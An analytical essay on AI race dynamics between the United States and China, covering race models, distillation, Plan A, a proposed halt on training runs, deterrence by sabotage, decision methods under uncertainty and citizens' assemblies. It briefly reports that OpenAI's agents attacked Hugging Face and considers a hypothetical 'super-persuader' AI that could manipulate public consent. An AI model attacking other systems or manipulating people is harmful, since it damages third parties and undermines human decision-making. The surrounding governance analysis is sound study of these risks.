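*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

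A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more ability matters compared with recklessness. When *µ* is small, almost any team can win by taking enough risk.

Take two teams that know nothing about either side's capability, so that each expects to win half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its own AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, or

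*s* × *e*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

When *e* and *µ* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The calculation changes if both teams know exactly how far ahead the leader is. The follower can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than the size of the lead. The follower finds that risk worth taking if the leader's safety is higher than the lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. The leader therefore cuts its safety to that level, and the follower no longer has a reason to compete. With a lead of 0.4 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

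Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does making ability matter more than recklessness. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

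Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their capabilities. In the second row, two teams without this information take full precautions because neither expects to gain enough from a risk. Once they have it, a team that is weak, or whose rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions.

Withholding measures of capability such as OpenAI's perplexity scores would not leave developers completely ignorant of capabilities, because they test their own models constantly. Which of the other two columns is better depends on the circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement, and an agreement could take them out of the equilibrium altogether.

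### Where the model no longer fits

In the race model, whoever finishes first takes the only prize. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this on the grounds that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable. In 2025, the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) adds that the two countries want different things, with the United States leading in large models that act as agents and China in AI for physical products. If second place is worth having, enmity is lower than the race metaphor implies. However, AI that rapidly improved itself could still make the race winner-take-all.

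The model also assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when no developer had won, so a careless developer that is behind the leaders can also be dangerous.

The model also doesn't include a government. A US company that stops alone would lose a lot of ground because its rivals are so close behind, but smaller steps would set it back less. Lifland reports that Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. He estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as research became automated, it would reach full automation about two weeks later than it otherwise would. A law could impose the same wait on every American company so that none would lose ground to another, but it couldn't bind China.

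The most important difference between the model and reality is that the model sets each team's capability independently. Real followers learn from leaders, so slowing the leader may slow them too.

### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds an average gap of seven months. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer than the gap between releases.

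The larger figure starts from computing power. IFP estimates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation closes about half of that gap. IFP bases this on fairly little evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model.

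Chinese companies benefit from American work in other ways, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. A company can use a method that an American rival has already shown to work and avoid paying for failed experiments. It can wait a few months and buy the same training data for perhaps a tenth of the price. Spies can steal research or a model's weights, and researchers can pick up ideas from blog posts and at parties.

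ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers have kept the gap small by using their chips more efficiently. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect them to find fewer improvements. Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

By IFP's figures, 16 times the compute, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. Larsen and Dean's proposal to reallocate compute would leave capability research with about 30% of its current share. If every American company did this and Chinese companies changed nothing, the American advantage would fall from 16-fold to about fivefold, and the lead from compute alone would eventually shrink from 13 months to a little over seven.

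How much of the lead remains after that depends on how drafting works. If drafting always halves the lead, the United States would keep between three and four months. If it always shortens the lead by six and a half months, almost nothing would remain. The first assumption is more plausible, since a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. This rough calculation fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under limits on compute, but probably not all of it.

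Holding back finished models works differently. A Chinese company can currently match a new American model about seven months after its release. If the American developer keeps the model to itself for six months, its Chinese rival has to work without it during that time. With no help at all, the rival would need 13 or 14 months from when the model was finished, so it would still catch up seven or eight months after the release. Customers would see about the same gap as today, although the actual gap between the developers would be larger. But research ideas and stolen weights can reach China before a release.

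In August, Lifland and colleagues gave the same reason for starting with American regulation. They argued that if US companies develop weaker models and methods, Chinese companies have less to distil or steal.

US developers are also making it harder for others to catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who are harvesting answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

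The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a source who says these safeguards have helped delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship model. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the licensing rule the US introduced in November cuts off all its overseas computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects losing access to American models' answers to slow the later training that updates existing models, and losing chips to slow the large pretraining runs behind new ones.

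Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports IFP estimates that overseas rental provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both would set China back by a little less than one doubling of compute, or about three months by the earlier calculation. The damage would be very uneven, since Alibaba and Tencent are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot depends on rented ones.

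These measures give American companies more room to slow down, but they also weaken the argument that an American slowdown would slow China too. If Chinese companies can no longer copy much, their pace depends mostly on their own chips and ideas, and an American slowdown would not affect it.

### The case that China would catch up

ChinaTalk's estimates could overstate the American lead. Asia Society reports that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 were within a few per cent of the best American ones. But a small difference in score can represent months of work, so the two sources conflict less than they seem to. In May, a four-month gap between open and closed models was only about 5% on Epoch AI's index.

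Moonshot denies that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. If Moonshot is right, Chinese companies depend less on American models than IFP thinks. Distillers can also get around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk describes resellers in China who provide access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming ability, which is the ability that matters most for automating AI research. The code and the steps the model took to write it remain visible, so a Chinese company can run the code, keep what works, and train on it.

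Chinese developers may find other chips as well. Mint reports that many of Nvidia's H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, and that intermediaries might rent computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

A more serious objection is that all these estimates describe a period in which people did most AI research. Once a Chinese company has a model that can do the research, it no longer needs to learn from American models, and it might get such a model by stealing one set of weights. Each month of lead also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If AI is advancing twice as fast as before, as METR found at Anthropic, a six-month delay gives up what used to be a year of progress.

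Even if ChinaTalk is right, a lead of several months allows only a short delay. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. That is far less than the many years Lifland's group wants. The group thinks a unilateral slowdown can show China that the United States is serious, but cannot replace an agreement.

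American politicians may also never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and should make that lead as large as possible. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the lead they want keeps growing because they fear China's other strengths. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of limited use without advanced chips. As for talent, of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

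Qian's argument reveals a gap in Amodei's. A larger lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to act more cautiously, and nobody has said when a leader would do that.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) answers this question with a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries act in their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how the United States and China could agree to slow down without trusting each other.

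The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. AI companies would stay independent but would have to publish their training methods. The agreement would ban the rapid improvement that comes from fully automated AI research and set a ceiling on AI capability that both countries would raise together. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems matched top human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040.

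Inspectors would need monitoring devices that do not exist yet, though the plan estimates they could be ready in one to two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Plan A estimates that governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. The estimate of more than a decade is one of the plan's weaker numbers. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, in less than four years 1.5% of today's chips could do what all of them can do now. Progress might be slower under an agreement, but Plan A would also publish methods that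 a secret project could copy. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

Plan A also prepares for the agreement to collapse. Both countries would have many more chips by then, so a new race would be faster than the old one. To limit this, each side would be able to disable the chips the other had added since the deal. Another option is for each country to build data centres abroad, where the other could destroy them without attacking its rival's homeland. For example, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

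The authors think China might agree because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. One of them concedes, in a reply to the forum critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. The authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it did, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

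### A halt on larger training runs

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a stricter agreement, also led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

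Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, after four years the same chips could take only about three weeks to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues regret this ban but consider it necessary.

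Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and intelligence work. To detect banned research, they would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The monitoring would still give governments a lot of power over those people. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think a private race to superintelligence creates more.

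The agreement is based on the assumption that existing models are not yet dangerous. If a model can already automate much of AI research, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Anthropic's measured speedup suggests that the assumption is already weaker than it was in 2025.

A halt lasting decades also has to survive many changes of government. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and gives this as a reason for Plan A to keep developing AI rather than stop. MIRI's proposal is simpler to understand and leaves more time for safety research, but Plan A gives both countries more to gain from staying in the agreement.

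### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain a race without a treaty. A country that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly disrupting its training runs or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. Each country would expect this and hold back. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

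This approach requires no trust and no shared definition of dangerous AI, but its vagueness is its main weakness. A missile launch is obvious, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like an ordinary one. A country that relied on spies could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Improvements in algorithms would be especially hard to see from outside. An attack on a data centre could also start a war.

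Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's threat to destroy chips as a version of the same idea. Under Plan A, however, the two countries would agree in advance which chips were at stake and how to disable them.

| Proposal | What it limits | How countries would detect cheating | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Speed of AI research and, in stages, capability | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, published methods | The rival disables chips added since the deal |
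| MIRI's agreement | Size of training runs, and research on more capable general AI | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Nothing by agreement; each country judges when a rival has gone too far | Mainly spying | Sabotage of the project |

### Can rivals check each other?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify some international agreements on AI, but expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Large data centres are much easier to inspect than drones, so agreements about training would be easier to verify than ones like Trump and Xi's informal understanding on military AI.

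Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that no inspection system removes the need for trust. The two governments would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settled disputes. Inspections can show that a country has broken a rule, but they can't give it a reason to keep the agreement once its leaders or its relative power have changed. This is a fair criticism of the word "trustless", which supporters use for Plan A, though arms-control agreements have worked for years without removing the need for trust.

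Since Amodei's call in September, China has made official statements about human control and a leading role for the United Nations, but they are too general to show whether it would join an agreement to slow down.

The United States could find out more without giving up its lead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Congress could make this less risky by deciding beforehand how much of the lead it is willing to lose. For example, the limits on American companies could loosen automatically if tests showed that Chinese models had come within three months of theirs.

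## How could such choices be made deliberately under uncertainty and disagreement?

To set such limits in advance, Congress would have to estimate how China would respond, which is a question of fact. It would also have to decide how much of the US lead to give up for more safety, which is a question of values. People can argue about both for years without finding out which one divides them. Several methods can help them choose while they still disagree, and a good one shows which parts of the disagreement affect the decision.

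### Planning for eight worlds

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) urge the US government to stop betting on a single prediction. Jake Sullivan was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the government.

They ask whether AI will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or plans to imitate others. Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds:

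| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise as in wartime, tighten export controls, seek mutual restraint |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard its lead and slow down so that safety keeps up |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare for attacks that use AI |
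| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| 5 | Limited and uneven | Hard | Racing | Invest for the long term and adopt AI quickly |
| 6 | Limited and uneven | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the benefits |
| 7 | Limited and uneven | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps by releasing safe ones openly |
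| 8 | Limited and uneven | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the global default |

A planner starts with the world that seems most likely, the base case, and checks whether a policy makes sense there. The planner then asks what would prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, however unlikely. Next, the planner looks for policies that work in several worlds, and notes which ones the government could reverse and which would do damage if the base case proved false. Sullivan and Feldman would keep a plan ready for every world and have intelligence agencies watch for signs that the odds had changed.

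Chip export controls do fairly well in this test. They are valuable when catching up is hard and China is racing. They are nearly useless if catching up is easy because China makes its own good chips, but they can still gain time if it is easy because of distillation or theft. Openly releasing the weights of the best models does much worse. It might help American systems spread in World 7, but it would give away the lead in World 1, and nobody could undo the release.

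Slowing down unilaterally looks most attractive in World 2, where no rival is close. The essay describes an agreement with China in World 1 as plausible but fragile. A deal might be easier to reach in World 3, because both governments would fear that terrorists or rogue states could copy superintelligence too.

The answers to the three questions affect one another, so a planner cannot simply multiply their probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence is 40% likely, catching up is 50% likely to be hard, and China is 60% likely to race. Multiplying these gives World 1 a probability of 12%. But if China would be 90% likely to race once it saw that superintelligence was possible and hard to copy, that probability rises to 18%. Sullivan and Feldman recognise this connection and add that American policy can make catching up harder.

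Choosing which questions to build scenarios around is also a judgement. RAND, a US research institute, built eight scenarios of its own by asking instead how centralised the development of artificial general intelligence is and what happens to the balance of power between countries. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control, but they don't ask how hard superintelligence would be to align. They would distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence once superintelligence was clearly within reach, which may be too late to plan for the dangerous kind.

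### Racing, pacing and halting

Suppose a government must choose between racing, pacing and halting without knowing how difficult alignment will be. It scores each possible outcome from 0 to 100 and calculates each policy's regret, which is how much worse that policy turns out than the best one the government could have chosen.

| Policy | Value if alignment is easy | Value if alignment is hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Maximum regret |
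|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pace | 90 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Halt | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Pacing is never the best policy in hindsight but is always close to it, so a government that wants to limit its maximum regret should choose pacing.

A government that is willing to estimate probabilities can compare expected values instead. If *p* is the chance that alignment is hard, racing is worth 100 − 100*p*, pacing 90 − 40*p* and halting 40 + 20*p*. Pacing is best when *p* is between 1/6 and 5/6, so people can disagree a great deal about how likely alignment is to be hard and still choose the same policy.

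Now suppose a rival will press on whatever the government does. If alignment is hard, the rival will probably cause the disaster itself, so the government's own caution achieves much less:

| Policy | Value if alignment is easy | Value if alignment is hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pace | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
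| Halt | 40 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

Pacing is now worth 90 − 80*p*, so it beats racing only if the chance that alignment is hard is above 1/2. Racing and pacing have the same maximum regret, so the government can use regret to rule out halting but not to choose between the other two.

Two ministers could agree on all these scores, and both put the chance that alignment is hard at 30%, yet still choose differently. Both value racing at 70, but one expects the rival to slow down too and values pacing at 78, while the other expects the rival to press on and values pacing at 66. They disagree about the rival, though it may look like a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Better evidence about alignment would make them agree on whether to race only if it moved their 30% estimate below 1/6, where both would race, or above 1/2, where neither would. If they kept that estimate but were unsure about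 the rival, pacing would be the better choice as long as they put the chance of the rival pressing on below two-thirds.

Other people disagree about the scores. Someone who thinks mostly of patients waiting for cures might score pacing at only 70 if alignment is easy. With that score in the first table, pacing beats racing only if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 3/8, up from 1/6. Someone who considers a catastrophe far worse than a lost opportunity might score racing at −500 if alignment is hard. Pacing then beats racing if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 1/56, which is less than 2%. Experiments on AI models could not settle which of these people is right.

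A table can easily hide such judgements. Scoring catastrophe at 0, for example, implies that moving from catastrophe to the best outcome is worth only twice as much as moving from 50 to 100. Minimising regret has the same problem because it uses the same scores, and it also ignores probabilities. In the first table, it selects pacing even if the chance that alignment is hard is 1%, when racing has an expected value of 99 and pacing about 90. Governments should therefore publish their scores along with their conclusions, so that others can change the scores and see whether the conclusions change.

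### Keeping options open

The example assumes that the government chooses only once, but it could choose again after learning more. Option value is the part of a decision's value that comes from leaving later choices open.

Suppose that one year of pacing would reveal whether alignment is easy or hard, and that the government could then switch to racing or halting, losing five points. It would score 95 if alignment is easy and 55 if it is hard. In the first table, if the two cases are equally likely, this raises the value of pacing from 70 to 75. Pacing also becomes the best choice over a wider range of probabilities, from 1/12 to 11/12 instead of from 1/6 to 5/6. Even people with quite extreme views might then agree to pace for a year.

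As with any delay, the extra value depends on learning something in the meantime and being able to act on it. If the government learned the truth but could no longer halt, because companies had become too powerful or rivals too close, pacing would be worth only 72.5. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has to avoid drastic steps and also invest in research and in its ability to enforce a halt.

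Some steps can be only partly reversed. Officials can withdraw an export licence, but they cannot recall chips that have already arrived. A government that requires companies to disclose how they use compute can later drop the requirement, but rivals will remember what they learned from the disclosures.

Waiting can permanently rule out some options. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* quotes Alex Sobel, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on human rights. He criticises the government's "wait and see" approach because the industry moves so fast that the government would notice growing risks late instead of building the capacity to deal with them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, some options will no longer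 be available to a legislature that studies them for two years.

People who fear losing control of AI think that delaying regulation may have irreversible effects, while people who fear China think the same about delaying development. Both can therefore appeal to a general preference for reversible steps, so that preference does not settle their disagreement. Each side has to say which option would be lost, when, and how valuable it would be to keep.

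A government that decides to wait can at least state in advance what evidence would end the wait, much as companies do in their if-then commitments. It can also set a date by which it will act on the best evidence it has. Otherwise, anyone who prefers delay can keep asking for one more study, whether they want to postpone regulation or extend a pause.

### Agreeing on a direction

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) addresses disagreement about values by looking for advice that people with very different values could accept. It considers how the arrival of superintelligence should change the policy each person already favours, rather than which policy is best. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for assigning every point an arrow with a direction and a length.

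Suppose *X* is how much emphasis someone thinks governments should put on economic equality today. The method is to find a simple function *f* such that the same person should want an emphasis of *f*(*X*) in the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. For example, *f* might add two points on a ten-point scale. A libertarian at 1 should then move to 3, and a socialist at 7 should move to 9. They would still be six points apart, but both could support a step toward more emphasis on equality.

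The approach fails if superintelligence's implications for each ideology are unrelated, because *f* would then be only a list of separate answers. But Bostrom and colleagues think they can find some directions that different ideologies share. For example, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to make sure she also gets some of the benefits.

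Great wealth would also make generosity cheaper. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if world output grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. Someone who opposes such a payment today because of its cost might support it then. Whether the people in charge cared about others at all would then matter more than how generous they were.

Power is harder to share than money, but most people have a selfish reason to support rules that keep it widely spread as long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

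Some of their criteria apply to how people make decisions. Because events may move unusually fast, they want governments to be able to decide quickly and act globally, or else to slow AI down enough for slower procedures to work. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law could meet this criterion if it became faster or if AI development slowed. Supporters of slowing AI and supporters of faster government could agree on the problem even if they preferred different remedies.

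Bostrom and colleagues exclude advice that would harm everyone if everyone followed it. Superintelligence might give each of two countries more reason to attack the other, but neither would want a general policy to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other". Advice to race harder would presumably fail the same test if it left all countries in greater danger.

The main weakness of the approach is that its criteria conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want both fast progress and safety, and both quick decisions and wisdom. Policymakers cannot work out how much of one to give up for another just from knowing that each deserves more emphasis than usual. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that their list is incomplete, and a reader complains in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* that they give no idea how much of what matters it covers. Their approach is better suited to finding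 the first measures that opponents can agree on than to choosing a final policy.

### Asking the public

In its November statement, OpenAI described how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer". It did not say who would ask it or how society would decide. The same month, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one," he replied, and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making these decisions.

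*Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), published by the conservative website Townhall, argues that voters should not make these choices either. It claims that fear outweighs everything else in such votes, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It prefers the market, where customers show companies what they want. Markets do give people a say over products they can refuse to buy, but someone like the girl in Azerbaijan would have no say because she would bear the risk without buying anything.

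Citizens' assemblies are another way to involve the public, besides referendums. Organisers choose residents by lot to hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, reports that more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums have been held worldwide. It cites growing evidence that they reduce polarisation and produce well-reasoned recommendations, but concedes that they are expensive, slow and hard to scale.

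In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over. Of these, 734 filled in a survey and 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers then drew 40 participants in a weighted lottery, which gave some volunteers a higher chance than others so that the group would resemble the population.

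The weighting corrected part of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. Among those who gave their political position, people on the right made up 11% of survey respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of assembly participants. Only about one in 40 of the people invited had volunteered, and no weighting could fully correct for that.

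The participants spent the first weekend learning about AI, questioning experts and politicians, and identifying eight groups of issues. On the second weekend they narrowed these to five issues, drafted 20 proposals, and made the final choices by vote. They called for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They summed up their view as "good servant, bad master", and also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

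In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate its development strictly. Only 10% had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities. Yet none of the assembly's proposals dealt with how fast companies should develop AI or whether they should build superintelligence. The participants chose their own issues, so the omission may reflect their priorities, what they heard from the experts, or both.

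A group of 40 is also too small to measure public opinion precisely. If 40 people chosen purely at random split 24 to 16, the usual margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so support in the population could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. An assembly is more useful for finding out what people recommend after they have thought about a problem together.

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discuss proposals from Colorado's AI law (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The lab compared them with control groups, which helps separate the effects of deliberation from those of the news. California instead opened its consultation to every resident in May 2026, so people chose whether to take part. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)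 reports strong support for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that an assembly representing humanity's diversity, independent of both AI companies and national governments, should set the pace of frontier development. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI aims more modestly to make public deliberation part of international AI governance.

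In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) asks which AI questions suit assemblies especially well. The invented example suggests that an assembly could set the scores in the table, while experts estimated the probabilities and published their disagreements. Forty residents have no special ability to estimate how hard alignment is or what China will do, but they are as entitled as anyone to say how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a delay in finding cures. The result might still depend mostly on the experts, but the public would have decided how much risk was worth taking.

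### Who asks the questions?

Whoever designs a public exercise can influence its result without telling participants what to think. The EPFL AI Center hosted the Swiss assembly, helped organise it and was one of its two funders, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to AI. One proposal asked for sustainable funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example. Participants also said they viewed AI more favourably by the end. They rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, so they apparently did not feel manipulated, though participants cannot easily notice which experts or questions the organisers left out.

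The risk is greater when a company runs the exercise. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticises a project in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. Anthropic decided whether and how to use the answers. Obsolete calls the project little more than "market research" because it asked people how they would adjust the technology but not whether anyone should build it. This is a strong objection to calling the project democratic control, though the answers may still have improved the model.

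Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies have no good plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and talk about "doing something democratic" in the hope that somebody will find one. OpenAI's appeal to society is open to this criticism until the company says what process it would accept and whether it would abide by the result.

AI could also distort a public decision. David Altman writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that campaigners already use it to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Bostrom and colleagues consider the extreme case of a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If such a system existed, people's consent to a policy would no longer show that it was acceptable to them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest counting consent as valid only if people had access to their own qualified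 AI adviser, but somebody would have to decide which advisers qualified.

Organisers can reduce the risk of capture by letting people with opposing views choose the experts together, publishing all the briefing material, and allowing participants to rewrite the question. The sponsor should also promise beforehand to answer every recommendation publicly. Independence would free Landemore's assembly from pressure by companies and governments, but the assembly could set the pace of AI development only if they had agreed in advance to follow its decisions.
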